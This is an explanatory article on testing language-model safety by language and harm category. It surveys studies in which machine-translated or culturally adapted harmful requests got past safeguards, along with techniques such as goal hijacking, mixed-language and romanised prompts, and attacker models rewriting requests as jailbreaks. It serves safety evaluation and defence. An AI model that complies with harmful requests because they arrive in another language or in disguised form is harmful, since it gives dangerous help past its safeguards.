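# Multilingual red-teaming by language and harm category: finding the most exposed pairs

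## What testing by language and harm category is, and where it began

Multilingual red-teaming by language and harm category tests the safety of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Testers send a model many kinds of harmful requests in many languages and record how often it gives a harmful answer for each combination of language and kind of harm. The method took shape in 2023, when three research groups found that models that refused nearly all dangerous requests in English answered many of them in other languages.

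### Basic terms

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict text from an enormous collection, most of it from the web. It picks up languages, facts and some knowledge that could help a bomb-maker or a fraudster. The developer then trains it further on a much smaller set of examples and human ratings. This later work includes safety training, which teaches the model to turn down harmful requests with answers called refusals. A common technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developer adjusts the first model until its answers score well.

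A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it should refuse. Red-teaming means deliberately looking for such failures, usually so the developer can fix them. Red-teamers sort their requests into harm categories, such as fraud, weapons or privacy violation, but the definitions of these categories vary between tests. The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that a human or automated judge rates as having produced a harmful answer.

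A low-resource language is one with little text available for training models. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, classified languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. Languages with more than 1% of the archive were high-resource, those with less than 0.1% were low-resource, and those in between were medium-resource. The classification doesn't depend on the number of speakers, so Bengali is low-resource despite having, by their figure, about 285 million native speakers.

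### A small grid

Suppose a developer tests a model on nine pairs, each combining one language with one harm category, and sends 100 requests for each pair. The attack success rates below are invented.

| | Fraud | Weapons | Privacy violation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2% | 1% | 3% | 2% |
| Indonesian | 4% | 2% | 3% | 3% |
| Swahili | 5% | 31% | 3% | 13% |
| Average | 4% | 11% | 3% | 6% |

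The model gives a harmful answer almost one time in three when asked about weapons in Swahili, but its average over the whole grid is 6%, which the developer might well accept. The averages for each language and category help only a little. On fraud and privacy, the model is about as safe in Swahili as in English, and on weapons it performs well in the other two languages. But from the 13% average for Swahili, a developer might conclude that the model is moderately weak in every category in that language, and from the 11% average for weapons, that it needs more safety training on weapons in general. Neither change would target the specific weakness on weapons in Swahili.

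A reader of the grid first wants to know which cells have high rates of harmful answers. The harder questions are about what each rate means. Would a different set of weapons requests also produce about 31 harmful answers in 100? Do those 31 answers contain anything a criminal could use? Is the rate due to the language, a batch of unusually tricky requests, or something particular to weapons in Swahili? Low rates can also be misleading. The 3% for privacy in Swahili may mean that the model refused, or that it did not understand what the user wanted.

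### The findings of 2023

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) reported the best-known early result in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*. They used Google Translate to put 520 harmful English instructions from AdvBench, a public test set, into twelve languages, gave them to OpenAI's GPT-4 and translated the answers back. Human annotators then classified each answer as engaging with the request, refusing it or being unclear. Fewer than 1% of the instructions got past the safeguards in English, but 79% did in at least one of four low-resource languages. Simple translation works far less well on newer models. In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) tried it on later commercial systems in four African languages, and the success rate exceeded 10% only on DeepSeek.

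The 79% is the share of instructions that worked in at least one of the four languages. That is the right measure for an attacker who can try all four, but it overstates the success rate of any single language. Zulu alone reached 53%, Scots Gaelic 43%, Hmong 29% and Guarani 16%. By the same combined measure, the medium-resource languages reached 22% and the high-resource ones 11%. The strongest ready-made English jailbreak prompt in the study succeeded 56% of the time, so plain translation into Zulu did nearly as well. About two-thirds of the answers in Hmong and Guarani were unclear, often because GPT-4 named the language or translated the request instead of answering it, so the lower figures for those languages are not evidence of better protection.

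Yong and colleagues broke their results down into 16 topics. In the low-resource languages, instructions about terrorism, financial manipulation and misinformation succeeded most often. Instructions about child sexual abuse material succeeded as often in the medium-resource languages as in the low-resource ones. This was because of Thai, even though only about 10% of all instructions in Thai had succeeded. The result is an early example of the kind of weak spot that a grid of languages and harm categories can reveal, but it is rough because the 520 instructions averaged only about 32 per topic.

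The 79% figure is better evidence that the model failed to refuse than that it gave useful instructions. An annotator who asks whether the model engaged with the request can say yes even if the answer is useless. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce the Scots Gaelic result and found the answers "generally vacuous or incoherent". Yong and colleagues also noted that the translated answers were less detailed than those produced by the English jailbreak prompt.

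Deng and colleagues used more careful translations. Native speakers translated 315 harmful English prompts into nine languages, three from each resource level, and the team ran them on ChatGPT and GPT-4. In English, under 1% of the answers were unsafe. The rate was 4.3% for ChatGPT and 3.6% for GPT-4 in the high-resource languages, and 14.9% and 10.2% in the low-resource languages. The often-repeated statement that low-resource languages are about three times as likely to draw harmful answers comes from these results.

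The threefold figure is an average, and for ChatGPT much of it comes from Bengali, which had an unsafe rate of 28%. Without Bengali, the low-resource languages Swahili and Javanese average about 8%, lower than the 11% for the medium-resource group of Arabic, Korean and Thai. For GPT-4, the low-resource rate is still higher without Bengali, at near 9% against 4% for the medium-resource group. Bengali also allows a rough comparison of the two studies. Both teams got about 13% on the same version of GPT-4, using different prompts and judges, but Yong and colleagues had classed Bengali as medium-resource. Much of the difference between the two headline numbers comes from which languages each team tested and how it combined the results.

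The two studies also differed in which users they considered. Yong and colleagues were chiefly worried about an English-speaking attacker who uses a cheap translation service to get around the safeguards, though they also noted that about 1.2 billion people speak low-resource languages. Deng and colleagues treated ordinary users and attackers separately. In their "unintentional" scenario, someone uses the model in Bengali or Swahili and encounters harmful content more often than an English speaker would. In their "intentional" scenario, a malicious user adds a jailbreak prompt to the translated request. The language's resource level made much less difference in the intentional scenario, perhaps because the jailbreak prompt accounted for most of the effect.

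*All Languages Matter* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2023), a third study from that autumn, was designed as a grid. It tested four models on 14 safety issues in ten widely spoken languages, with 200 prompts for each pair of issue and language. All four models were less safe outside English. ChatGPT's rate of unsafe answers rose from 1% in English to an average of 16% in the other languages, and that of Google's PaLM-2 rose from 10% to 19%.

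### The explanation offered at the time

In 2023, most researchers based their explanation on the two stages of training. Pretraining text contains many languages, so a model learns to understand and write at least some Zulu or Bengali. Safety training came later and used mostly English examples. As a result, the model can answer some harmful requests that it has had little practice in refusing. Yong and colleagues called this mismatched generalization, an existing term for safety training that fails to carry over to a domain where the model is capable. On this account, a language is most exposed when the model knows it well enough to give useful answers but has had very little safety training in it. When the model hardly knows the language, its answers are harmless because it doesn't understand the request, which fits the Hmong and Guarani results.

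It was a hypothesis, and its proponents could not test it on GPT-4 because OpenAI had not published the model's training data. Yong and colleagues wrote that they had shown how the safeguards fail, but not why. Later work on models that researchers can inspect has supported part of the hypothesis and made the rest less certain. *The Language Barrier* (2024) reports that models that have only been pretrained comply with harmful requests in all languages alike, and that the gap between languages appears only after safety training, as the hypothesis predicts. But the paper also traces the gap's likely origin to the shortage of low-resource text in pretraining, and reports that more pretraining on multilingual text helped. If so, translating the safety examples alone may not be enough.

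Some researchers have found a single internal pattern that accompanies refusal in all the languages they examined, which suggests that models' ability to refuse extends beyond English. According to work that *Minionese* (2026) cites, the failure happens before refusal begins, because models distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones less sharply outside English and so don't always start to refuse.

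Newer results are hard to reconcile with a simple version of the hypothesis. Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *ROK-FORTRESS*, reran the prompts of Deng and colleagues on 13 later models and found an average gap between low- and high-resource languages of 2.3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The gap was still 17 points for one small model, Llama 3.1-8B. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, tested eight open models in up to 60 languages. Translated requests succeeded less than 1% of the time on two of the models. On Olmo 3.1, the success rate rose from zero in English to 13.7% in translation, while Llama 3.3 did worst in English. English-heavy safety training may still explain results like Olmo's, but it is not a reliable general guide to which languages are exposed, so testers have to measure exposure directly.

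### How little of the research looks beyond English

Few researchers have measured this. In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) reviewed nearly 300 papers from 2020 to 2024, drawn from the conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main professional body for language technology. They picked out papers with "safe" or "safety" in the abstract, discarded the 28% that were about something else, and noted which languages each remaining paper covered. They counted six papers on English alone and one on anything else in 2020, compared with 118 and 35 in 2024. Chinese, the second most studied language, appeared about a tenth as often as English.

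The gap that the review describes as widening grew in number of papers, but the share of papers that included other languages stayed a little under a quarter in both 2023 and 2024. The team chose these venues because they expected more linguistic variety there than at the big machine-learning conferences, so the field as a whole may be more English-centred than the counts suggest.

Counting papers also overstates the attention smaller languages receive, because most of them appear only in studies of many languages at once. Afrikaans, for example, appeared in only one paper, along with about 30 other languages. Half of the English-only papers did not name the language they studied. The review found a similar shortfall among developers. Of 24 leading models with a published system report, 20 offered wide multilingual support, but only five of the reports described safety training and red-teaming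 in several languages.

Even researchers who test many languages tend to publish the average. The review reworked the results of Wang and colleagues to show how this can hide a model's weakness in particular languages. ChatGPT had the highest average harmlessness over ten languages, at 86%, followed by PaLM-2 at 82%. But when the two were compared by their scores in their worst languages, PaLM-2 was ahead, with 70% to ChatGPT's 63%. The open model Vicuna averaged 69%, but scored 94% in English and 18% in Bengali.

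## Choosing the languages and harm categories

A test can only find weak pairs among those it includes, and each pair needs its own prompts. The total is the number of languages times the number of categories times the number of prompts per pair, so a test with 20 languages, 20 categories and 200 prompts per pair would need 80,000 prompts. Testers therefore leave out most languages and sort harms into a fairly short list, and both choices affect which pair scores worst.

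### Selecting languages

One approach is to test the most widely spoken languages, because a failure there could harm more people. Wang and colleagues did this for their XSafety benchmark, and also required that current models could converse in each language. Their ten languages include English, Chinese, Hindi and Bengali. Requiring conversational ability reduces incomprehension, meaning answers that are harmless only because the model can't understand or write the language. But the two conditions exclude languages such as Zulu, in which GPT-4 complied with harmful requests most often in the 2023 tests by Yong, Menghini and Bach.

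Deng and colleagues chose languages by how much text each has on the web. Before building their benchmark, MultiJail, they ran a pilot with 15 harmful English prompts, which they translated with Google Translate to cover 30 languages, ten from each resource level. ChatGPT's average rate of unsafe answers rose from about 11% in the high-resource group to 55% in the low-resource group. But the groups also differ in script and region. Eight of the ten low-resource languages use a non-Latin script, compared with three of the ten high-resource ones. Seven of the low-resource languages come from South Asia, and only Swahili comes from Africa. The pilot therefore can't separate the effect of scarce training text from the effects of script and region.

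Choosing languages from different families and scripts helps with that problem but can leave out low-resource languages. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) uses English, Chinese, German, Arabic, Vietnamese, Indonesian, Russian and Hindi. They cover a good range of families and scripts, but none is low-resource by Deng and colleagues' classification.

Whether a language counts as low-resource depends on the measure. Swahili is low-resource by its share of Common Crawl, but *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) classifies it as mid-resource because it appears in more curated datasets than Hausa, the paper's low-resource example. Chinese is high-resource by its share of Common Crawl, but it makes up only 0.13% of the pretraining data for Meta's Llama 2, according to Wang and colleagues. A figure for "low-resource languages" may also cover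 very few of them. The low-resource group in the 12-language benchmark from *LinguaSafe* (Ning, Gu and colleagues, 2025) consists of Malay and Bengali.

Some testers choose countries rather than languages. For *XL-SafetyBench*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) picked ten countries, because laws, institutions and common crimes differ between countries that share a language, and tested one language in each. Their Spanish prompts are about Spain and their Arabic prompts about the United Arab Emirates, so the results may not hold for Mexico or Egypt.

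### The Frontier Model Forum's tiers

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, combines several of these criteria in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (July 2026). The brief covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks. It recommends choosing languages by number of speakers, variety of language families and scripts, low-resource status, regional threat activity, and how likely attackers are to exploit weaker protection.

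Regional threat activity means that people who might seek this kind of help are active where the language is used. Unlike the other criteria, it depends on the harm as well as the language. If a hacking group works in Russian, that is a reason to run more tests on cyberattacks in Russian, but not more tests on self-harm.

There are more than 7,000 languages, too many to test in depth, so the Forum suggests three tiers of coverage. High-priority languages would get full evaluation. The Forum would choose these by number of speakers, presence of risky actors, variety of language families and scripts, and available resources. A second group would get basic evaluation. Low-resource languages would get a minimum level of safety and research on particular gaps.

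For jailbreak tests, the Forum wants a broader selection of languages than ordinary use would justify, because an attacker can exploit any language, including one that few people use with the model. The attacker doesn't need to speak the language, as the machine-translated Scots Gaelic prompts of 2023 showed.

The brief does not specify how many languages belong in each tier or how to weigh the criteria against each other. Its argument for testing a wide range of languages is also strongest for the harms it covers, where the main worry is a determined attacker. With self-harm or dangerous medical advice, the person at risk is often an ordinary user writing in their own language, so the number of speakers should count for more.

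### Dialects, mixed languages and romanised text

A row labelled "Hindi" in a grid usually means standard Hindi in its own script. Many people type Hindi in Latin letters or switch between Hindi and English within a sentence, and a model's safeguards may work less well on that text. The Forum lists both as ways to get around protections. Mixed-language prompts can defeat filters trained mostly on one language at a time. Romanised spelling can get past a filter that matches particular patterns, while the model can still interpret the request. In these cases the weak point may be the filter, so the Forum recommends testing the model and the finished product separately.

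Each variety a tester wants to rank needs its own row. To match XSafety's number of prompts per language, adding romanised Hindi would take another 2,800. Existing resources are small. *BabelSafe* (2026) describes a red-teaming set of 315 prompts for mixed-language text. English has varieties too. *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a set of 6,448 prompts that combine text and images, covers six Asia-Pacific countries, using the local variety of English and one or two official languages for each.

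### Four schemes of harm categories

MultiJail takes its 18 categories from existing labels. Deng and colleagues drew 300 of their 315 English prompts from a red-teaming collection by Anthropic, which had tagged each prompt with the safety issues it raised. The other 15 were the pilot prompts from OpenAI's report on GPT-4, which the team tagged the same way. A prompt can have several tags, so one harmful answer can raise the rate in more than one category.

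XSafety has 14 categories, but only eight are kinds of harm: insults, unfairness, crime, physical harm, mental health, privacy and property, ethics, and physical safety that requires common sense. The other six are ways of asking, such as "goal hijacking", in which the user adds an instruction meant to make the model ignore the original request. ChatGPT gave unsafe answers most often to the common-sense questions, which are multiple-choice, and to goal-hijacking prompts. A developer can learn from the goal-hijacking result that the technique works, but not which harmful subjects need attention.

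LinguaSafe groups harms into five broad domains, divided into 23 subtypes. Each prompt has a severity rating from 0 to 3. Prompts rated 0 are harmless but look risky, and Ning and colleagues included them to test whether models refuse too much.

MLCommons, a non-profit consortium of companies and academics, created the AILuminate benchmark. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) sets out 12 hazard categories with written rules for which answers are acceptable. Five concern physical harm, such as violent crimes and indiscriminate weapons, and five concern other harm, such as defamation and hate. The last two, sexual content and specialised advice, depend on context, and a tester can drop them where they don't apply. The first version was in English only. According to MLCommons' *Expanding AILuminate*, the benchmark now also covers French and, to a limited extent, Chinese.

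The table compares the four with XL-SafetyBench. The prompts per pair are averages unless the design fixes them.

| Benchmark | Built by | Languages | Categories | Prompts per pair | Origin of the prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiJail | Deng and colleagues | 10 | 18, overlapping | About 17, more with overlaps | English, translated by native speakers |
| XSafety | Wang and colleagues | 10 | 14, including 6 attack types | 200 | Mostly Chinese, machine-translated and professionally corrected |
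| LinguaSafe | Ning and colleagues | 12 | 5 domains or 23 subtypes | About 750 or 163 | Native, translated and culturally adapted text |
| AILuminate v1.0 | Ghosh and colleagues | 1 | 12 | 1,000 in each of two sets | New prompts from three suppliers, in US English |
| XL-SafetyBench | Choi and colleagues | 10 countries, one language each | 5 categories or 50 subcategories | 90 or 9 | Drafted by AI in the local language, selected by native speakers |

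MultiJail has 3,150 prompts across 180 language-category pairs, or 17.5 per pair if each prompt is counted once. The true average is higher because some prompts have more than one category tag, but the categories differ in size, so some pairs may still have fewer. With 17 prompts, a single harmful answer changes a pair's rate by about six percentage points. XSafety has 28,000 prompts across 140 pairs, exactly 200 per pair. Its eight kinds of harm account for 80 of those pairs and 16,000 of the prompts.

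LinguaSafe has roughly 45,000 entries, a large number per domain on average, but that count includes harmless prompts, and an average can hide how few entries some languages or domains have. Onuoha and colleagues, who audited 20 safety datasets, warn that a dataset advertised as having 14 languages and 20,000 examples may have only a few hundred machine-translated prompts in a particular low-resource language, checked by one person.

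AILuminate has by far the most prompts per category. No benchmark has that depth in dozens of languages because each new language requires so many prompts. Adding one to AILuminate would need 12,000 for the official set alone.

### How categories create and remove a worst pair

In the invented grid of the previous section, the model gave harmful answers to 31% of weapons requests in Swahili. Suppose the developer had merged weapons with five other kinds of crime, with equal numbers of prompts for each, and the model's rate in Swahili was 4% for each of the other five. The merged rate would be 8.5%, so the developer would rank any pair at 10% above it and look there first, even though the model would be just as dangerous.

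AILuminate has a category of this kind, "nonviolent crimes", which covers fraud, theft, drugs, illegal firearms, hacking and crimes against individuals such as threats. Deng and colleagues single out two weak pairs for ChatGPT, weapons in Bengali and substance abuse in Thai. AILuminate's rules would group requests about illegal drugs with all those other crimes and split requests about weapons, putting firearms under nonviolent crimes and chemical weapons or powerful explosives under indiscriminate weapons. Either weak pair could then go unnoticed. By contrast, *LLMs Lost in Translation*, which applies a detailed scheme to five European languages, reports that Meta's Llama 3.2 was especially unsafe on tax crime in Italian, a result that a single category for all crime would probably have hidden.

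Splitting a category has the opposite effect. Suppose 40 of the 100 Swahili weapons requests were about explosives, and these drew 26 of the 31 harmful answers. If explosives were a separate category, Swahili explosives requests would be the worst pair, with a rate of 65%, compared with 8% for the remaining Swahili weapons requests. That difference would be useful to know, but smaller categories leave fewer prompts per pair, so some pairs will have extreme rates by chance.

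Labeling prompts with fine categories at the start is safer, since a tester can merge them later but would have to relabel every prompt to split a broad one. The tester should also decide which level of category detail to rank before seeing the results. Otherwise, the tester could easily pick, perhaps without meaning to, the level that gives the most striking worst pair.

### Why results from two schemes rarely line up

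Categories with similar names can cover different things. In AILuminate, an answer violates the privacy rule if it contains sensitive personal information that isn't public. XSafety's "privacy and property" category also includes advice with major consequences, such as advice about marriage or investments. AILuminate classes investment advice as specialised advice and allows it with a disclaimer. Stock tips with a disclaimer would therefore pass in AILuminate, but a judge using XSafety's definition might count them as a privacy and property failure.

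Category labels can also be wrong when researchers reuse prompts. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) sampled 300 harmful prompts using groups inherited from earlier work, then compared those groups with the prompts' original categories. Of the 79 prompts in the "physical harm" group, 44 were originally about copyright. The final analysis kept 15 prompts in the group, none of them from those 44. If the 44 had stayed, a high rate for physical harm in some language might have meant only that the model was reproducing copyrighted text.

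Another difficulty is that a category usually describes the prompt, while the harm is in the answer. AILuminate counts every harmful answer under the category of its prompt. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that this can mislead, because a defamation prompt might lead to an answer that defames nobody but helps someone commit a crime.

Sometimes two schemes barely overlap. Onuoha and colleagues sorted safety data into six categories: hate speech, harassment, self-harm, extremism, sexual content and misinformation. They found a careful government-backed test in Swahili, but it covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which fit none of the six. Someone who read that Swahili had been tested might wrongly assume the test covered self-harm. To compare two benchmarks properly, a researcher has to relabel both sets of prompts under one scheme or keep only the categories whose definitions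 match.

### Harms that an English-made scheme misses

According to Ghosh and colleagues, AILuminate's prompts and guidelines are written in American English and follow US norms. A scheme made this way can overlook harms that have no close equivalent in the United States. Choi and colleagues give the example of *jeonse*, a Korean arrangement in which a tenant pays the landlord a large lump-sum deposit. Fraudsters have ways of stealing these deposits that a translation of a generic English fraud prompt would not cover. Caste is another example. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) includes it as one of five topics for 12 South Asian languages, alongside religion, gender, health and politics.

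Other omissions involve requests that seem innocent. MLCommons' *The Performance and Representation Gap* (2026) describes a user who asks whether to give a Chinese colleague a clock as a retirement present. The Chinese phrase for giving a clock sounds like one for attending to someone's funeral, so a good answer would mention the problem. Local law can create similar problems, for instance where criticising a monarch is a crime. Whether such cases belong in a grid of harmful requests is debatable, because the right response is a warning, and refusing would be unhelpful. Choi and colleagues test and score them separately.

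Adding local harms makes languages harder to compare. Wang and colleagues started from a Chinese scheme and removed prompts tied to Chinese culture so that the rest would suit all ten languages. Choi and colleagues included both shared and local harms, giving each of their five categories five subcategories that are the same everywhere and five that are specific to the country. Language models with web search proposed the local subcategories, and two native speakers per country ranked them. Only the shared subcategories can be compared between countries, and even their prompts refer to local banks and apps. A benchmark called ML-Bench instead bases its tests in 14 languages on regional regulations, according to *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026).

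Some pairs have little existing data. Onuoha and colleagues found no natively written data on self-harm or sexual content in either Hausa or Swahili, so a tester who includes those pairs has to translate prompts or commission new ones. MLCommons commissioned new prompts for Hindi, where the Indian organisation Tattle Civic Tech worked with social workers, psychologists and journalists to produce 1,000 prompts on hate and 1,000 on sex-related crimes.

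## Writing the test prompts and choosing the attack methods

After choosing languages and harm categories, a tester needs prompts for each pair. The tester can translate existing English prompts, have native speakers write new ones, or compromise by adapting the English prompts to the country of the target language. Translation makes languages easy to compare because the requests stay the same, but nobody in that country would make some of those requests. Locally written prompts are more realistic, but a Swahili set and a Korean set then differ in content as well as language.

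The tester must also decide whether to make each request directly, wrap it in a jailbreak prompt or work towards it over several turns of conversation. Either decision can change which pair of language and harm category scores worst.

### Translating English prompts

Translation produces matched prompts, meaning the same requests in every language. If a model complies with 5 of 100 fraud requests in English and 20 of the same 100 in Thai, the extra 15 can't be due to a harder set of requests. Being able to make this comparison is the main reason to use translation, as most multilingual tests do.

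The comparison only works if the translations are accurate. Researchers have found errors even in MultiJail, which native speakers translated, and machine translation is less reliable in low-resource languages. Marx and Dunaiski used Google Translate to put prompts into Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu, then translated them back into English and measured how much had changed. They kept only the prompts that scored more than one standard deviation above their language's average on three similarity measures, which left 47 of about 300 single prompts and 55 of 537 conversations. Such strict filtering may favour short, simple requests. It also doesn't make translation quality equal across languages, because the average, and therefore the threshold, was lower for Xhosa than for Afrikaans.

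*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined machine translation with human correction for seven African languages. An automatic scorer flagged weak translations, and two translators per language corrected the text. Yoruba needed a separate translation model because Google Translate did not reliably keep its accent marks and commercial language models often refused harmful prompts.

A prompt can be translated accurately and still be something that speakers of the target language are unlikely to ask. For example, the English source for TukaBench includes a prompt about cheating in online exams. Someone in Uganda might be more likely to ask about the national school exams, but a translator wouldn't make that change unless told to.

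### Adapting prompts to the country

Cultural adaptation keeps the aim of a request and changes its people, places, institutions and laws. *CAGE* (2026) describes a way to automate much of this. A language model replaces the specific parts of an English prompt, such as the action, the target and the place, with labelled blanks. It then fills the blanks with details from the target country's news, laws and online forums.

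*Culturally-Adapted Red-Teaming Across East and Southeast Asian Contexts* (Choi, Lim and Kim, 2026) used this method to compare adaptation with translation. For each of four languages, the researchers made 500 translated and 500 adapted prompts from the same English originals, across 12 harm categories. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote both versions, and local experts supplied the background material and reviewed the adapted prompts. The researchers tested the prompts on four fairly small open models, and GPT-4.1 judged the answers. The table shows average attack success rates.

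| Language | Translated | Adapted | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 29.1% | 38.2% | +9.1 |
| Japanese | 25.9% | 33.8% | +7.9 |
| Thai | 36.0% | 47.8% | +11.8 |
| Khmer | 51.6% | 60.1% | +8.5 |

Adapted prompts had a success rate 9.3 points higher on average than translated prompts, and the rate was higher in all 16 combinations of language and model. The four languages ranked in the same order of exposure with either kind of prompt, from Khmer (the most exposed) to Japanese (the least), so a tester who only wanted that ranking could have used translation.

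The choice matters more for individual pairs. Adaptation raised the success rate in 44 of the 48 pairs, but by very different amounts. The rate rose by 24.4 points for bias and hate in Khmer and fell by 15.5 for false information in Korean, a difference of about 40 points. A tester therefore can't correct results from translated prompts by adding nine points to every pair. Some of the variation is probably chance, since each pair had only about 42 prompts. The smallest of the four falls, 1.5 points for illegal activities in Japanese, means very little.

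The adapted prompts may have succeeded more often than the translated ones because they expressed their harm category more fully. In Choi, Lim and Kim's study, GPT-4.1 rated each prompt on this from 0 to 5, and the Japanese prompts for toxic language averaged 0.56 when translated and 4.25 when adapted. The researchers attribute the difference in success solely to cultural context, because each translated prompt and its adapted partner share an English original.

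Adaptation can also change the request itself. In the paper's example, an English prompt asks for an article insulting Black people in New York, and the Korean version asks for one insulting people from the Gyeongsang region. Regional prejudice is a problem in Korea, and a model whose safety training concentrated on American racism could easily fail to refuse the Korean request. But the same model might comply just as readily with an English request to insult people from an American region, in which case the weakness has little to do with Korean.

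To find out, a tester also needs the adapted prompts in English, which Akinode and colleagues have. Two native speakers took 100 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench, a public English test set, and adapted them in English to African settings. Translators then put both the original and the adapted versions into the seven African languages. The team added 343 newly written prompts about African settings, also in English and in translation. The table gives attack success rates for direct requests, averaged over the nine models with published rates for each language.

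| Prompts | English | African languages | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench originals | 5.8% | 15.3% | +9.5 |
| Adapted to African settings | 17.0% | 20.5% | +3.5 |
| Newly written about African settings | 22.5% | 20.1% | −2.4 |

With the original prompts, the African languages looked more than twice as exposed as English. Adapting the prompts raised the attack success rate by 11 points in English but only 5 in the African languages, which closed most of the gap. With the new prompts, English was slightly more exposed. These models seem to be weak on African subject matter in any language, and testing only translated prompts would have overstated the effect of the languages themselves.

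Other explanations are possible. JailbreakBench has been public since 2024, and developers may have trained their models to refuse its English prompts or similar ones, which would make the English rate on the originals unusually low. The adapted prompts are also more detailed than the originals, and Akinode and colleagues say that the two are not strictly equivalent. The gap also did not close for every model. Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with 17% of the adapted prompts in English and 38% in the African languages.

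### Varying the language and the setting separately

Lee and colleagues built the English control into ROK-FORTRESS, a benchmark of 1,235 tasks about national security and public safety. Of these, 670 mention particular places, people or institutions, and each comes in four versions.

| | American setting | Korean setting |
|---|---|---|
| English | Original | Adapted, not translated |
| Korean | Translated, not adapted | Translated and adapted |

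The other 565 tasks have no local references, so they need only an English and a Korean version. Native Korean speakers translated and adapted the tasks without AI tools. They replaced each American reference with a comparable Korean one, such as a Korean military test site for an American one, and kept the aim of the request the same. The team scored each answer for risk from 0 to 100, giving more weight to more dangerous details.

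The design allows three calculations. The effect of language is the score in English minus the score in Korean, on the tasks without local references. The effect of setting is the score for the American setting minus the score for the Korean one, averaged over the two languages. The interaction shows whether switching to Korean has the same effect in both settings:

interaction = (English, American − Korean, American) − (English, Korean setting − Korean, Korean setting)

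Lee and colleagues found that the Korean language lowered risk by about 10 points on average across 14 models, and the Korean setting lowered it by about 4, although they had expected the setting to get past safeguards built around Western examples. For most models, the interaction between language and setting was too small to distinguish from zero. For two Korean models, K-EXAONE and Kanana 2, the drop in risk from switching to Korean was 7 to 8 points smaller when the setting was also Korean, so adding the separate effects of language and setting would have given the wrong result for fully adapted prompts.

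These results conflict with those of Choi, Lim and Kim, who found that adapted Korean prompts had a success rate 9 points higher than translated ones. In ROK-FORTRESS, adapted prompts succeeded less often than translated ones against 11 of the 14 models. The two teams tested different harms and models, and they adapted their prompts differently. Lee and colleagues swapped American details for Korean equivalents, whereas Choi, Lim and Kim added new material from Korean news and forums, which can introduce a harm absent from the English prompt. Whether adapted prompts are more dangerous therefore depends on what the adapters change.

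### Prompts written for one country

An adapted prompt still starts from a harm described in English, but people who know the country can start from local harms instead. For the new prompts in TukaBench, data collectors in Nigeria wrote about subjects such as local government and regional conflict, without seeing JailbreakBench. But they wrote in English, and native speakers of the seven languages then translated the prompts and changed the local details. The team also used GPT-5.2 to discard prompts it easily refused. That filter favours prompts that work in English, which may partly explain why English had the highest rate on this set.

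XL-SafetyBench, from a separate team led by another Choi, relies more on AI. A language model drafted 16 requests for each of a country's 50 subcategories. A second model picked the best four, and two native speakers chose three of those. An attacker model then rewrote each request as a jailbreak prompt until it had three working versions, one for each of three trial models. This produced 450 prompts for each of the ten countries. The remaining 1,000 of the benchmark's 5,500 cases test cultural awareness.

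Averaged over ten leading models, the attack success rate ranged from 34.5% for the United States to 52.8% for South Korea and 57.0% for the United Arab Emirates. The order doesn't follow the amount of text available in each language, since the rate was higher for Spain (48.3%) than for India in Hindi or Indonesia in Indonesian. But because each country was tested in only one language, the Emirati result could come from Arabic, the local subject matter or both. It could also come from the jailbreak wording, because the attacker model may have disguised requests better for some countries than for others. The differences between countries are small compared with those between models, whose success rates ranged from 2.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 98.8% for Mistral Large 3.

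Open competitions collect prompts from many more people. In March 2026 the GSMA, the trade association of mobile phone operators, and Zindi, an African data-science platform, opened a contest to find weaknesses in models trained or used in Africa. Zindi's *The African Trust & Safety LLM Challenge* (2026) asked entrants for each prompt, the model's answer and labels describing the attack. According to GSMA's *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark*, 320 participants submitted more than 42,000 attacks. The organisers removed near-duplicates, had several AI judges score each attack, and kept only those that worked repeatedly under controlled conditions. The resulting public set contains 4,216 tests, and tech.africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages* (2026) dates it to 29 July.

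The organisers published no scores for models, and nobody can calculate success rates from the tests alone, because the failed attempts are missing. Swahili accounts for 33.4% of the tests and Akan for 3.2%, partly because of who took part. If every language had the same proportion of each harm category, there would be about 200 tests for harmful instructions in Swahili and eight for hate and harassment in Akan. The contest rules also influenced the mix of tests, because Zindi based a fifth of each entrant's score on diversity of languages, attacks and risks.

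A developer could run all 4,216 tests on a new model and get a success rate for each pair. The rates would show which known attacks still work, which is useful for checking a fix. They would not show whether Swahili is more exposed than Hausa, because every test has already worked on some model and the tests in one language have no counterparts in the others.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, has organised challenges on a similar principle with partner institutes in other countries. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary* lists nine countries, each of which tested English as well as a local language. The English tests give each team a baseline. If the Thai team breaks a model far more often in Thai than in English, the team's skill is unlikely to explain the gap. GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk*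 reports that the 2026 challenge drew experts from 14 Asia-Pacific countries.

A sensible grid has a core of matched prompts in every language and a separate set of local prompts for each country. The tester ranks pairs on the core prompts and uses the local ones to look for harms the core misses. Each adapted or local prompt should also have an English version, as in TukaBench and ROK-FORTRESS. Without it, the tester can't tell whether a high rate for caste prompts in Hindi means the model is weak in Hindi or weak on caste.

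### The attack method as a third dimension

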